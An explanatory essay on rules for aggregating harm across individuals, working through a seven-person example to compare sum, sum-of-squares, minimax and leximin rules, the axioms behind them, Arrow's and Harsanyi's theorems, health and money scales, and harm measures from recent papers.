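# Rules for aggregating harm across individuals

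## What does it mean to aggregate harm?

To aggregate harm is to combine the harms that an action does to different people into one judgement of how harmful the action is overall. The problem arises when each option would harm different people by different amounts, as when a city can run a motorway through one neighbourhood or another. Usually no option is less harmful to everyone, so choosing requires a rule for deciding whether a grave harm to one person is worse than moderate harms to two, or small harms to many. Most of the tools for comparing such rules come from social choice theory, the study of how individual inputs such as votes, preferences or levels of welfare combine into collective judgements or decisions.

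Automation has made the choice of rule a practical matter, because one piece of software can make the same trade-off for a very large number of people. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, imagine a manufacturer that must set one typical speed for all its driverless cars. A trip at the speed limit carries a one in a million chance of a fatal crash, and a trip at 80 per cent of the limit carries half that risk. Over a billion trips, the slower speed would reduce expected deaths from about 1,000 to 500, but nearly every trip would take a little longer. Electricity grid operators face a similar choice with lower stakes. When the lines are full, an operator must make some owners of solar panels feed in less power, and it can keep the total cut small, keep the largest cut small, or follow some compromise. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*,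 observe that engineers now make such decisions on society's behalf, mostly by following industry convention.

### Seven people, three options

Suppose there are seven people, and harm is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Option A harms one person by 60. Option B harms two others, by 35 and 30. Option C harms the remaining four by 25 each.

| Option | Harm to persons 1 to 7 | Total | Sum of squares | Largest harm |
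|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | **60** | 3,600 | 60 |
| B | 0, 35, 30, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 65 | **2,125** | 35 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100 | 2,500 | **25** |

Three rules give different results from the same 21 numbers. Under the sum rule, the best option is the one with the smallest total harm, which is A. Squaring each harm before adding gives large harms more than proportional weight and makes B the best option. The minimax rule considers only the worst-harmed person under each option. That person is harmed least under C, so C is best by this rule, even though it does the most harm in total and harms the most people.

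Each row of numbers is a harm profile, which lists how much an option harms each person. Every entry depends on a baseline, the level of well-being below which a person counts as harmed. Beckers and colleagues call it the default utility and measure harm, roughly, by how far an action leaves someone below it, though their full definition adds conditions about causation. In their example, medication doesn't cure a patient but keeps them stable at a well-being of 0.5, on a scale where full health is 1. Prescribing it does a harm of 0.5 if the baseline is full health, but no harm if the baseline is the condition the patient has long been used to. The choice of baseline can therefore determine which option is best, whichever rule is used. If person 1's baseline were 30 points lower, A would do a harm of only 30 and would be the best option on the sum of squares too.

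An aggregation rule ranks harm profiles or turns each into a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that such a rule is a mapping from profiles to verdicts, however it is computed. Taking the total and taking the average are different procedures, but among seven people they always rank the options alike, so as rankings they are one rule. A rule of this kind also uses only the information in the profile. Whether person 1 agreed to run the risk, or whether A involves injuring that person on purpose, makes no difference unless it changes the 60.

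### Total, inequality and opinion

The amount of harm is different from how unequally it is distributed, though the two are easy to confuse. The Gini index, a widely used measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone bears the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large group bears it all. For the harms in the example, it is 0.86 under A, 0.73 under B and 0.43 under C. An option D that harms all seven people by 60 would have a Gini index of 0, the best possible score, although D is as bad as A for person 1 and far worse for the other six. In a two-person example from Hall and colleagues, harms of 3 and 3 score better on the index than harms of 1 and 2, though both people are worse off. Three other common inequality measures have the same problem.

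Totals have the opposite defect. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) objects that Bentham and the utilitarians after him looked only at the sum of utilities and ignored its distribution. A total harm of 100 is the same whether four people share it or one person bears it. One remedy is to adjust the total for inequality. Hall and colleagues list a rule that multiplies the average cost by 1 plus the Gini index, or by 1 plus some fraction of it. Multiplying the totals in the example by 1 plus the full Gini index gives 111.4 for A, 112.1 for B, 142.9 for C and 420 for D. D drops to last place, and A stays narrowly first.

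Adding up opinions differs from adding up harms because votes don't measure how much each voter has at stake. Suppose the seven people each vote for whichever option harms them less, and abstain if both harm them equally. A beats B by two votes to one and beats C by four to one. If the harm to person 1 rises from 60 to 100, no vote changes, although A's total harm now exceeds B's by 35.

Sen traces the two approaches to different eighteenth-century founders. The French mathematicians Borda and Condorcet studied votes, while Bentham compared the gains and losses of different people. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory in 1951, worked only with rankings. He proved that no method can turn people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent collective ranking while meeting a few mild conditions. Sen responded, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy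 also reports, that social evaluation needs more information than rankings contain, such as comparable measures of welfare. Harm profiles supply this kind of information.

Combining opinions about the size of one person's harm is different from aggregating harms across people. If three doctors put the harm to person 1 at 50, 60 and 70, they disagree about a single fact, and at most one of them is right. Averaging their answers gives an estimate of one entry in the profile. But persons 1 and 2 suffer different harms under A and B even when nobody is mistaken, and averaging expert judgements doesn't determine how to trade one person's harm against the other's.

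### The axioms

With two voters, two candidates and the possibility of a tied result, there are 81 different aggregation rules. With three voters there are 6,561. Harm profiles contain numbers rather than choices between two names, so they allow infinitely many rules. Theorists narrow these down with axioms, which are conditions they think an acceptable rule should meet. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2025) sets out most of the standard axioms for welfare. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) restates the axioms for overall harm, which Cousins calls "malfare".

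Anonymity means that swapping which person bears which harm does not change the ranking. If A hurt person 7 instead of person 1, its ranking against B and C would stay the same. This sounds like equal treatment, but it can make a rule overlook how harm is spread across groups. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. One harms people at random, and the other harms only members of a poor minority. Many people would judge the two very differently, which an anonymous rule that looks only at individual harms cannot do.

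The Pareto principle holds that if everyone is at least as well off under one option and someone is better off, that option is better. Cutting the harm of 30 in option B to 10 must therefore improve B. Minimax violates the principle because it treats both versions of B as equally good, since the largest harm is 35 in each. It does satisfy a weaker Pareto principle that applies only when everyone gains. Leximin, the lexical version of minimax, satisfies the stronger principle by breaking ties according to the harm to the second-worst-harmed person, then the third, and so on. The Pareto principle alone cannot rank A, B and C, because each option spares people whom the others harm.

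Separability requires that people who are equally affected by two options have no influence on how those options rank. Suppose persons 4 to 7 each suffer a harm of 50 under both A and B. The totals become 260 for A and 265 for B, so A still ranks better. The Gini-corrected scores become 340 for A and 323.6 for B, which violates separability because harms that occur under both options have reversed the ranking. Whether this is a fault is disputable, since someone who cares about inequality may think that how bad a harm of 60 is depends on how everyone else is doing.

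The transfer principle, or Pigou-Dalton principle, is that moving a unit of harm from a more harmed person to a less harmed one, without reversing their order, does not make things worse. Moving two units within B changes harms of 35 and 30 to 33 and 32. The total stays at 65, the sum of squares falls from 2,125 to 2,113 and the largest harm falls to 33, so all three rules comply with the principle. A rule that added up the square roots of harms would violate it. Moving 20 of person 1's 60 units to somebody unharmed would raise the score from 7.7 to 10.8, so the rule would favour concentrating harm on one person.

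Replication invariance requires that copying the whole population any number of times not change the ranking. With ten copies of everyone, A harms ten people by 60, and the totals of 600, 650 and 1,000 keep their order. One plausible rule that fails this test sorts the harms from largest to smallest and weights them 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, with each weight nine tenths of the one before. It picks A among seven people but C among seventy, because little weight is left for the harms that come after the largest ones.

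Two further conditions are independence of irrelevant alternatives and continuity. Independence requires the ranking of A and B to depend only on the harms under A and B. One way to put people on a common scale violates it by dividing each person's harm by the range of harms that person could suffer across the options. A then scores 1 and B scores 2. If we add an option that harms persons 2 and 3 by 100 each, B's score drops to 0.65, and B now beats A because of an option that nobody would choose. Continuity excludes reversals caused by vanishingly small changes. Leximin violates it, since an option that harms one person by 25 is better than C, but if that harm is 25.001, C is better. Hall and colleagues cite a theorem that explains why engineers want both conditions. Given at least three possible outcomes, any consistent ranking that satisfies both conditions and the weak Pareto principle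 amounts to comparing a single number computed from each profile.

### What a characterisation proves

An axiomatic characterisation is a theorem stating that only one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies a given set of axioms. The mathematician Kenneth May proved an early example in 1952. He showed that, for votes between two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible set of votes, treats voters alike, treats the options alike and responds positively to changes of vote. Sen likens the method to brinkmanship, because the theorist keeps adding axioms until only one rule satisfies them all, and then has to stop because no rule may satisfy a further axiom as well.

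The sum rule, the sum of squares and leximin all satisfy the five axioms of anonymity, Pareto, separability, transfer and replication invariance, but they pick A, B and C respectively. Adding continuity and a requirement that the unit of measurement should not matter removes leximin, but still does not determine which option to choose in the example. Cousins shows that axioms close to these leave only rules that rank options by the sum of each person's harm raised to some power p, with p at least 1. A power of 1 selects A, 2 selects B and 3 selects C.

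Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, argue that the right rule depends on both the axioms and how far costs can be compared between people. If the numbers in the example show only who is worse off than whom, any rescaling that keeps the order, such as squaring every harm, would describe the facts equally well. Squaring moves the lowest total from A to B, so the sum rule's result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, while C still has the smallest maximum harm. If instead a unit of harm means the same for everybody but the zero points differ, it makes no sense to ask who is worst off. The right rule is then a weighted sum, with equal weights if anonymity holds.

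The rest is judgement about the axioms themselves. *Utilitarianism on the front lines* (2022), a paper on public ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic, describes the usual procedure. The theorist looks for a class of cases where the surviving rule gives an unacceptable answer, writes a new axiom for that class, and finds out which of the old axioms can be kept. This shows what must be given up to keep each axiom, but not which axioms to keep, and the paper relies on intuition for that choice.

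Sakamoto proves that leximin is the only rule satisfying anonymity, the Pareto principle, replication invariance and what he calls strong non-aggregation. Applied to harm, strong non-aggregation means that for any loss to one person, there is some smaller loss such that sparing that person takes priority, however many less-harmed people must bear the smaller loss instead. Many people would accept this when weighing one life against a million brief headaches. It is easy to miss that accepting the other three axioms as well commits them to leximin, which would harm a million people by 25 each rather than one person by 26. Anyone who rejects that choice has to give up at least one of the four axioms.

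## When is it right to add harms up?

Adding harms up makes sense only if a unit of harm matters equally whoever suffers it. Beckers and colleagues point out this assumption as soon as they propose adding harms, and a small error in it can change the result. In the seven-person example, option A harms person 1 by 60, slightly less than the total harm of 65 under option B. If a unit of harm to person 1 mattered 9 per cent more than a unit to anyone else, A would score 65.4 and B would be better. Probably no one can compare two people's suffering that precisely.

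In the 1930s many economists concluded that nobody could compare one person's utility with another's. Sen quotes Lionel Robbins, an influential sceptic, who wrote that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Economists who agreed with him stopped adding utilities and worked only with each person's ranking of the possible outcomes, which left them with little more than the Pareto principle.

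### Arrow's theorem

The conditions that Arrow set for turning individual rankings into a collective one look mild, as the list in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Ordering: the collective ranking covers every pair of options and never runs in a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone ranks X above Y, so does the collective ranking.
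- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions once there are three or more options. Majority voting meets every condition except ordering. Suppose options X, Y and Z harm Ann by 0, 10 and 20, Bob by 20, 0 and 10, and Carl by 10, 20 and 0. Ann and Carl vote for X over Y, Ann and Bob vote for Y over Z, and Bob and Carl vote for Z over X, so the collective ranking is circular. If Ann's harm under Z were 90, the votes would be the same and the ranking would still be circular, but anyone who could compare her harm with the others' would reject Z.

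Sen's remedy, richer information than rankings contain, works only if that information compares people with one another. Sen proved that having people report how strongly they feel, with numbers instead of rankings, doesn't help as long as each person's numbers have their own unit and zero. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) explain why in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. Comparing the size of two changes takes at least three measurements, but the independence condition allows only two per person, one for X and one for Y. If Ann's harms are 0 and 10 on a private scale, 3 and 4 would describe them equally well, and so would 0 and 1,000. Only their order carries any information. Knowing only which of two people is worse off, the crudest comparison between people, is enough to escape Arrow's result.

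The comparisons do not have to be exact, either. Sen observes that, even without a precise scale for everyone's feelings, one can accept that Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. In the seven-person example, suppose one person's unit of harm may be worth up to 1.5 times another's, but nobody knows whose is worth more. Options A and B still do less harm than option C, because multiplying their totals of 60 and 65 by 1.5 gives 90 and 97.5, and C's total is 100. Rough comparisons are therefore enough to reject C under the sum rule, but A and B are too close to rank.

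### Which comparisons allow which rules

The same harms can be represented by different numbers, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Theorists specify what is comparable between people by listing the changes to the numbers that would leave the facts the same. An aggregation rule must then give the same ranking before and after any such change, a requirement d'Aspremont and Gevers call an invariance axiom. In the table below, to "stretch" a scale is to change its numbers in any way that keeps their order.

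| What is comparable between people | Changes that leave the facts the same | A rule this allows | Best option in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate stretch for each person | Dictatorship | The dictator's favourite |
| Whether someone suffers any harm | A separate stretch for each person that keeps zero at zero | Head-count | A |
| Levels of harm | One stretch, the same for everyone | Minimax, leximin | C |
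| Differences in harm | A common change of unit and a separate shift for each person | Sum | A |
| Levels, differences and a fixed zero | A common change of unit | Sum of squares | B |

The head-count rule ranks options by how many people they harm and breaks ties using one fixed person's preference. It picks A because A harms one person, while B harms two and C harms four. It would still pick A if the harm to that one person were 6,000.

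Using the sum rule requires knowing only the differences in harm between options. Suppose everyone except person 1 turns out to be 40 points worse off under all three options than the original figures showed. The totals for A, B and C each rise by 240, to 300, 305 and 340, so their order doesn't change. But the largest harms are now 60, 75 and 65, so the minimax choice changes from C to A. The sums of squares become 13,200, 16,925 and 20,100, so the sum-of-squares choice changes from B to A. Someone who can compare only differences cannot tell the original figures from the new ones, and so has no sound basis for using minimax or the sum of squares.

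The sum of squares also requires a harm scale whose zero marks something real rather than being set by convention. Adding 150 to every harm in the original example, for all seven people, preserves every comparison of harm levels and of the differences between them. Yet the sum of squares is now 179,100 for A and 179,125 for B, which puts A narrowly ahead.

### The sum rule and leximin

d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that the sum rule is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, the Pareto principle, independence of irrelevant alternatives and the invariance axiom for differences. Their proof is short enough to run on options A and B. First reduce person 3's harm in B from 30 to 25, so that both options have a total of 60. Anonymity allows each list of harms to be sorted from largest to smallest, which gives 60 and 0 for A, and 35 and 25 for the altered B, followed by zeros. Because only differences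 count, subtracting 35 from the first place in both lists changes nothing. That leaves 25 and 0 for A, and 0 and 25 for B. These are the same numbers in a different order, so by anonymity the two options are equally good. The real B harms person 3 by 5 more than the altered one, so by the Pareto principle it is worse than A. Repeating these steps reduces any two lists with equal totals to the same list.

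The proof depends mainly on the invariance axiom, which, as d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge, already contains the sum rule's lack of concern for how well-being is distributed. The axiom requires people to ignore that person 1 is far worse off than person 2, even when they can see it. The theorem is therefore a good argument for adding harms when people can compare only differences in well-being, but a much weaker one when they can also compare levels, because they would then need a separate reason to disregard those levels.

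If levels of harm are comparable across people but differences are not, a similar set of axioms leads to leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst-off person. D'Aspremont and Gevers keep anonymity, the Pareto principle and independence, and add separability and a minimal equity condition. Suppose a choice would reduce either one person's harm from 50 to 49 or another's from 40 to 10. The first person is worse off either way. On a scale that shows only levels, a reduction of 1 is indistinguishable from a reduction of 30, so the rule must give priority in all such conflicts either to the worse-off person or to the better-off person. The equity condition excludes only the second rule, called leximax. Some philosophers accept absolute priority for the worse off on moral grounds, but in this theorem it results from a lack of information.

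The sum rule also satisfies separability and the equity condition, so the two sets of axioms differ only in what they treat as comparable. d'Aspremont and Gevers think that anyone who can compare people at all should be able to compare both levels and differences, so they see no real advantage in leximin's seeming to require less information. They left open which rules would satisfy the axioms if both were comparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Deschamps and Gevers showed a year later that without a fixed zero, only leximin and rules that agree with the sum rule except possibly when totals tie would do so. With a fixed zero, the sum of squares and many other rules become possible again.

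### Harsanyi's argument from risk

The economist John Harsanyi's 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* gives an argument for adding that doesn't begin by ignoring levels. It uses von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which are numbers that decision theorists derive from a person's attitudes to gambles. If no loss is set at zero, and Ann finds losing a finger for certain exactly as bad as a one in ten chance of losing a hand, then losing a hand gets ten times the number that losing a finger gets. If her preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, she always prefers the gamble with the smallest expected harm on this scale.

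In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves states Harsanyi's theorem with three premises. The first is that the ranking of gambles by how good they are for each individual obeys expected utility theory, and the second is that the ranking by how good they are for society does too. The third is that the Pareto principle applies to gambles, so two gambles that are equally good for everyone are equally good for society. Harsanyi proved that if these premises hold, gambles must be ranked for society by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

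The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two people. Let D stand for how bad an outcome is for society, and compare two gambles on the toss of a coin. In one, heads harms only Ann and tails harms only Bob. In the other, heads harms both and tails harms neither. Ann has a half chance of the same harm in each gamble, and so does Bob, so the gambles are equally good for both of them. By the Pareto principle they are equally good for society. Because society goes by expected values, it follows that

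½ D(Ann) + ½ D(Bob) = ½ D(both) + ½ D(neither).

If we set D(neither) to zero, D(both) equals D(Ann) plus D(Bob), so the badness of harming two people is the sum of the badness of harming each.

The last step is to show that D rises in proportion to each person's harm. A one in four chance of a harm of 60 is exactly as bad for Ann as a certain harm of 15, because that is how her scale works. By the Pareto principle it is also just as bad for society, so D for a harm of 15 is a quarter of D for a harm of 60. The same holds for any other fraction, and for Bob. Society's score for an outcome must therefore be *a* times Ann's harm plus *b* times Bob's harm, for some fixed weights *a* and *b*. Both weights are positive because making either person better off is an improvement.

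The theorem does not determine the weights a and b. Ann's numbers come from her gambles and Bob's from his, so they have no common unit, and choosing the weights raises the old problem of comparing people again. Greaves accepts this criticism. Harsanyi tried to get equal weights from a second argument, in which an impartial judge imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in society. In a passage quoted in *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he concludes that such a judge would rank societies by average utility. But the judge still has to put Ann's life and Bob's life on one scale to know which to fear more. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment and concluded that people who did not know their own position would choose the option whose worst-off member is best off.

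#### Do the utilities measure well-being?

A different objection, from Sen and the economist John Weymark, is that von Neumann-Morgenstern numbers describe attitudes to gambles and need not be proportional to how much harm people suffer. Suppose the 0 to 100 scale in the seven-person example measures real loss of well-being, but everyone is cautious and finds a sure harm of 30 just as bad as a one in four chance of a harm of 60. Then the number for 60 must be four times the number for 30. Squaring the harms gives this ratio, since 3,600 is four times 900. If everyone's attitudes to risk follow the squares throughout, then by Harsanyi's theorem society should add up squared harms. With equal weights, this makes B the best option, even though A has the smallest total loss of well-being. More generally, Fleurbaey notes in *Whither Social Choice?* that the theorem is compatible with any separable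 rule if one chooses suitable utilities.

In an exchange that Greaves reprints, Sen wrote that "there is no obligation to talk about V-values only", V-values being his name for the numbers derived from gambles. Harsanyi answered that anyone who uses these numbers to evaluate policies but refuses to call them welfare is a utilitarian in disguise. Greaves concedes that this misses Sen's point, but she still defends Harsanyi because she thinks Sen and Weymark are disputing the meaning of a word. Before decision theory, she argues, words such as "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning. People could say that one outcome was better for Ann than another, but nothing settled whether the gap was twice as large as some other gap. On her account, Harsanyi proposed one way to make this precise, then showed that utilitarianism holds if one accepts it.

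Her reply is convincing where no other measure of harm exists. It helps less where there is already a scale, such as days in hospital or a panel's severity scores, because the theorem gives no reason to add those numbers unless they also match people's attitudes to risk. Anyone using Harsanyi's argument would have to check, for example, that people consider a one in two chance of a harm scored 60 to be as bad as a certain harm scored 30.

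#### Must society obey expected utility theory?

Others reject the premise that society should rank gambles by expected value. The economist Peter Diamond objected that society may have reason to give people a fair chance, even when the outcomes are equally bad whoever loses. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online essay about designing an AI that acts for everyone, gives the standard reply. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) If the AI maximises the expected value of anything other than a weighted sum of people's utilities, it may choose an option that every person considers worse. The essay presents this as a reason not to add a term for equality. But this reply depends on the premise that the AI should maximise the expected value of something,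 which Diamond's supporters reject.

A commenter on the essay describes two agents who want incompatible things done with the universe, each with a 30 per cent chance of getting its way by fighting. An AI that must leave neither worse off than if they fought can toss a coin, which gives each a 50 per cent chance, but it cannot just pick one of them to get its way. Under expected utility theory, a coin toss between two outcomes can never be better than both of them. Another participant suggested tossing the coin first and then building an AI that obeys the theory. The commenter replied that the agents would still have done the hard part themselves by agreeing on a fair lottery, and that the AI would not represent their joint preferences.

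The Pareto premise is open to doubt too. The two coin tosses in the proof are equally good for Ann and for Bob, but someone who cares about equality may prefer the one in which both suffer or neither does. The premise also becomes doubtful when people disagree about the odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Their agreement is a poor reason to think the duel a good idea. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this example because it takes the probabilities as given, but critics and supporters of real policies often disagree about the probabilities.

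Fleurbaey shows that abandoning either premise has drawbacks. Rules based on each person's expected well-being can lead a planner to let people gamble and then take away the prizes. Rules based only on the final distribution can reject a choice that everyone favours. These problems give Harsanyi's theorem some force even for people who dislike its conclusion. Still, the theorem supports adding only a particular kind of number, only when people agree on the probabilities, and it doesn't supply the weights.

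### Money and healthy years

Governments that have to compare very different harms still need a common scale, usually money or years of healthy life.

The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay to reduce small risks of death, per expected death avoided. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The figure applies to small risks spread over many people and does not measure what a particular person would pay to escape certain death.

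Rich people will usually pay more for the same safety because they have more money. Suppose residents of a rich district would pay 200 dollars for this reduction in risk and residents of a poor one 20. A planner who added these amounts without weighting them would value a statistical life at 20 million dollars in the rich district and 2 million in the poor one, and would send dangerous traffic through the poor one. Regulators can avoid this by using one average value for everybody, but that is also a moral decision about weights. A single value per death also leaves out how many more years the victim would have lived, and it doesn't cover injuries unless someone prices them separately. Fleurbaey complains that cost-benefit analysts still mostly add up monetary gains and losses, and seldom use a formula that makes the weights explicit.

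One disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one lost year of healthy life. A death counts as one DALY for each year the person could otherwise have expected to live. A year of illness or disability counts as a fraction of a DALY, set by a weight that runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Ten years of a condition with a weight of 0.2 count as 2 DALYs, and a death at age 40, with 45 more years expected, counts as 45.

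This scale has a common unit and a meaningful zero, so it could support any of the rules discussed so far, including minimax and the sum of squares. Health statisticians normally add DALYs up. They therefore count the death of one 40-year-old as equal to 225 people living for one year with a condition weighted at 0.2. The DALY also omits all harms outside health, such as lost income, lost privacy or the grief of relatives.

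The weights depend on who is asked. People who have lived with a disability for years may rate it as less bad than healthy people do, and it isn't obvious whose rating is right. Sen warns against relying on satisfaction alone. Someone who has been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to enjoy small things and to want only what is within reach, but they are still deprived. A scale based on satisfaction can therefore record the least harm for people who have endured the most. Sen would rather compare what people are able to do and be, which he calls their capabilities.

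### Who bears the harm

Even if harms are measured perfectly, their total doesn't show who suffers them. This is sometimes harmless. d'Aspremont and Gevers note that if two people differ only in name, and each extra dollar does them less good than the last, maximising total utility gives them equal incomes. But Sen points out that if one of them benefits less from every dollar because of a disability, the same rule gives that person a smaller income, even though they are already worse off.

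Harm can also fall unequally on groups. Suppose two policies each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000, the first at random and the second only within one minority. Under the sum rule, the two policies are equally harmful. Beckers and colleagues therefore sketch a correction. Policymakers first list the groups that no policy should harm disproportionately. They then add up the harms as before, but add a penalty α if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population average by β.

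Suppose the list includes a group of 2,000 people, and all 1,000 victims of the second policy belong to it. The average harm is 0.5 in the group and 0.01 in the population, a gap of 0.49. With β at 0.1 and α at 500, this policy scores 1,500. Under the random policy, everyone has an expected harm of 0.01, so there is no gap and the score stays at 1,000. α is therefore the amount of extra harm worth accepting to avoid a disproportionate burden. Here, a random policy would be preferable as long as it harmed fewer than 1,500 people.

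The penalty applies either in full or not at all. If 219 of the 1,000 victims belong to the group, its average is 0.1095, the gap is 0.0995 and there is no penalty. With 221, the gap is 0.1005 and the full 500 points apply. The penalty does not increase after that, so a policy with 221 victims in the group scores the same as one with 1,000.

The threshold also causes a worse problem. If the policy with 221 victims in the group harmed another 100 people spread across the rest of the population, the population average would rise from 0.01 to 0.011, the gap would shrink to 0.0995, and the penalty would disappear. The score would fall from 1,500 to 1,100, so the rule would rank the policy as better because it harmed 100 more people, even though it helped nobody. This violates the Pareto principle. A penalty that grew gradually with the gap would remove the jump, and if it grew slowly enough,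 it would also avoid this reversal.

A gradual penalty would still depend on which groups are listed. If policymakers list only a wider district of 20,000 residents that includes the 2,000, the average harm in the district is 0.05, the gap is 0.04, and the policy that concentrates all its victims in one group escapes the penalty. Beckers and colleagues recognise that the relevant groups need not be defined by ethnicity or gender. A new motorway might harm a mixed middle-class neighbourhood that nobody had thought to list. They also point out that if every available policy harms some listed group, the policies are again compared by total harm alone.

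One of their suggestions is to list every small set of people, such as all sets of up to five. In the seven-person example, the worst-harmed person exceeds the average by 51.4 under A, 25.7 under B and 10.7 under C. With α at 50, setting β to 30 penalises only A and makes B the best option. Lowering β to 20 also penalises B, and C becomes best with a score of 100, against 110 for A and 115 for B. Lowering β to 10 penalises all three options and makes A best again, even though the purpose of lowering β was to protect people in person 1's position.

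## Is minimising total harm the same as maximising total welfare?

The sum rule counts losses but not gains, so the option with the least total harm may not be the one that leaves people best off overall. Suppose option B in the seven-person example also made persons 4 to 7 better off by 10 each. Its total harm would still be 65, so option A, with 60, would still be best under the sum rule. But B's losses minus its gains would come to 25, so anyone maximising total welfare would choose B.

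How far the two aims differ depends on how one measures harm. Beckers and colleagues use this formula:

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

Here u(o) is the person's well-being in the actual outcome, u(o′) is their well-being in the outcome of some alternative action, and d is the baseline. The harm is the baseline or the person's well-being in the alternative outcome, whichever is lower, minus their well-being in the actual outcome. If the result is negative, the harm is zero. If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the largest harm counts. The action must also have caused the outcome, and it matters how "caused" is defined.

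They illustrate the formula with a restaurant bill of $100, where the customary tip of $20 is the waiter's baseline. If Alice has only $5 and no way to get more, leaving $1 harms the waiter by $4, not $19, because $5 is the most she could have left. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, although the waiter would be better off with all $30. Similarly, if person 1 in the seven-person example were ill and would end up 40 points below the baseline even under B or C, A would harm them by 20 points, not 60.

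Minimising total harm is the same as maximising total welfare if no option lifts anyone above their baseline. Otherwise the two can conflict. This follows from the formula, at least if an action causes a bad outcome only when some alternative would have avoided it. For each person, let M be their baseline or the best outcome any available option offers them, whichever is lower. The harm an option does them is M minus their well-being under that option, leaving out any well-being above the baseline. Since M is the same whichever option is chosen, the option with the least total harm is the one with the most total well-being, counting each person's well-being only up to their baseline.

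### When gains don't count

Because gains above the baseline don't count, they cannot offset harm to someone else. Beckers and colleagues see this as an advantage and apply it to a familiar objection to utilitarianism. Billy, who is healthy, is walking past a hospital where five patients will die unless each receives a different organ, and there are no other donors. Killing Billy for his organs would save five people and kill one, so it would maximise total welfare. Beckers and colleagues set the baseline at each person's current state of health. On their account, killing Billy harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

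This result depends on what "current state of health" means. Suppose Billy's well-being is 100, each of the five patients' is 30, and death counts as 0. If the patients' baseline is 30, letting them die when a transplant would have saved them does a total harm of 150, against 100 for killing Billy. If everyone's baseline is full health, leaving Billy alone does a harm of 500. Leaving him alone is harmless only if the patients' baseline is the death they are already heading for. The formula therefore rules out killing Billy only if we have already decided, on other grounds, that the patients' need gives them no claim on his organs.

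Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, regard disagreement about the baseline as a feature of their approach, because it shows what people are arguing about. They imagine a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a doctor would probably have found, while the hospital argues that using the system is the best policy and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. Their definition of harm makes the dispute clearer, but a court would still have to choose the baseline to decide whether the hospital had harmed anyone.

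Because it ignores gains, minimising total harm can also mean rejecting a policy that everyone prefers. Suppose a policy gives each of 1,000 people a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 1, with harm measured against how they would fare without it. Vaccination is a bit like this, since most people gain some protection and a few react badly. About 100 people will lose 1 each, so the expected harm is 100, while doing nothing harms nobody. Minimising expected harm therefore means rejecting the policy, even though it is worth 8.9 to each person on average and all 1,000 prefer it. The result would be the same if the gain were 10,000. Rejecting the policy violates the Pareto principle for gambles, one of the premises of Harsanyi's theorem.

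The same can happen with a single patient. Suppose surgery could restore a patient on long-term medication to full health, but with a small risk of death. If their baseline is the condition they are used to, minimising harm favours the medication however small the risk. Beckers and colleagues think this captures a sensible reluctance to gamble when a good enough outcome is guaranteed. That is plausible if three in ten patients die in surgery, but much less so if one in a million does.

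Using a range instead of a single baseline can soften the result. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a child's birthday party where guests are expected to bring a present worth $15 to $20. A cheaper present is a harm, a more expensive one is a benefit, and anything in between is neither. If losses of up to 1 fell within such a range, the policy for 1,000 people would harm nobody. But then a policy that took 1 from each of them and gave nothing back wouldn't harm anybody either.

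### Giving harm extra weight

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, count benefits but give harms more weight. They measure both against a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment, rather than a baseline level of well-being. An action harms someone to the extent that they would have been better off under the default, and benefits them to the extent that they would have been worse off.

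They prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals the difference in expected welfare between that action and the default. In any particular case either the harm or the benefit is zero, and the other is the whole difference, so averaging over the cases gives the result. Anyone who weighs harm and benefit equally is therefore just maximising expected welfare. To give harm more weight, Richens and colleagues choose the action with the highest value of

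U − λh

where U is expected welfare, h is expected harm and λ is a number they call harm aversion. With λ at 0 this is ordinary welfare maximisation. With λ at 2, an action has to bring more than three units of benefit for each unit of harm to be better than the default.

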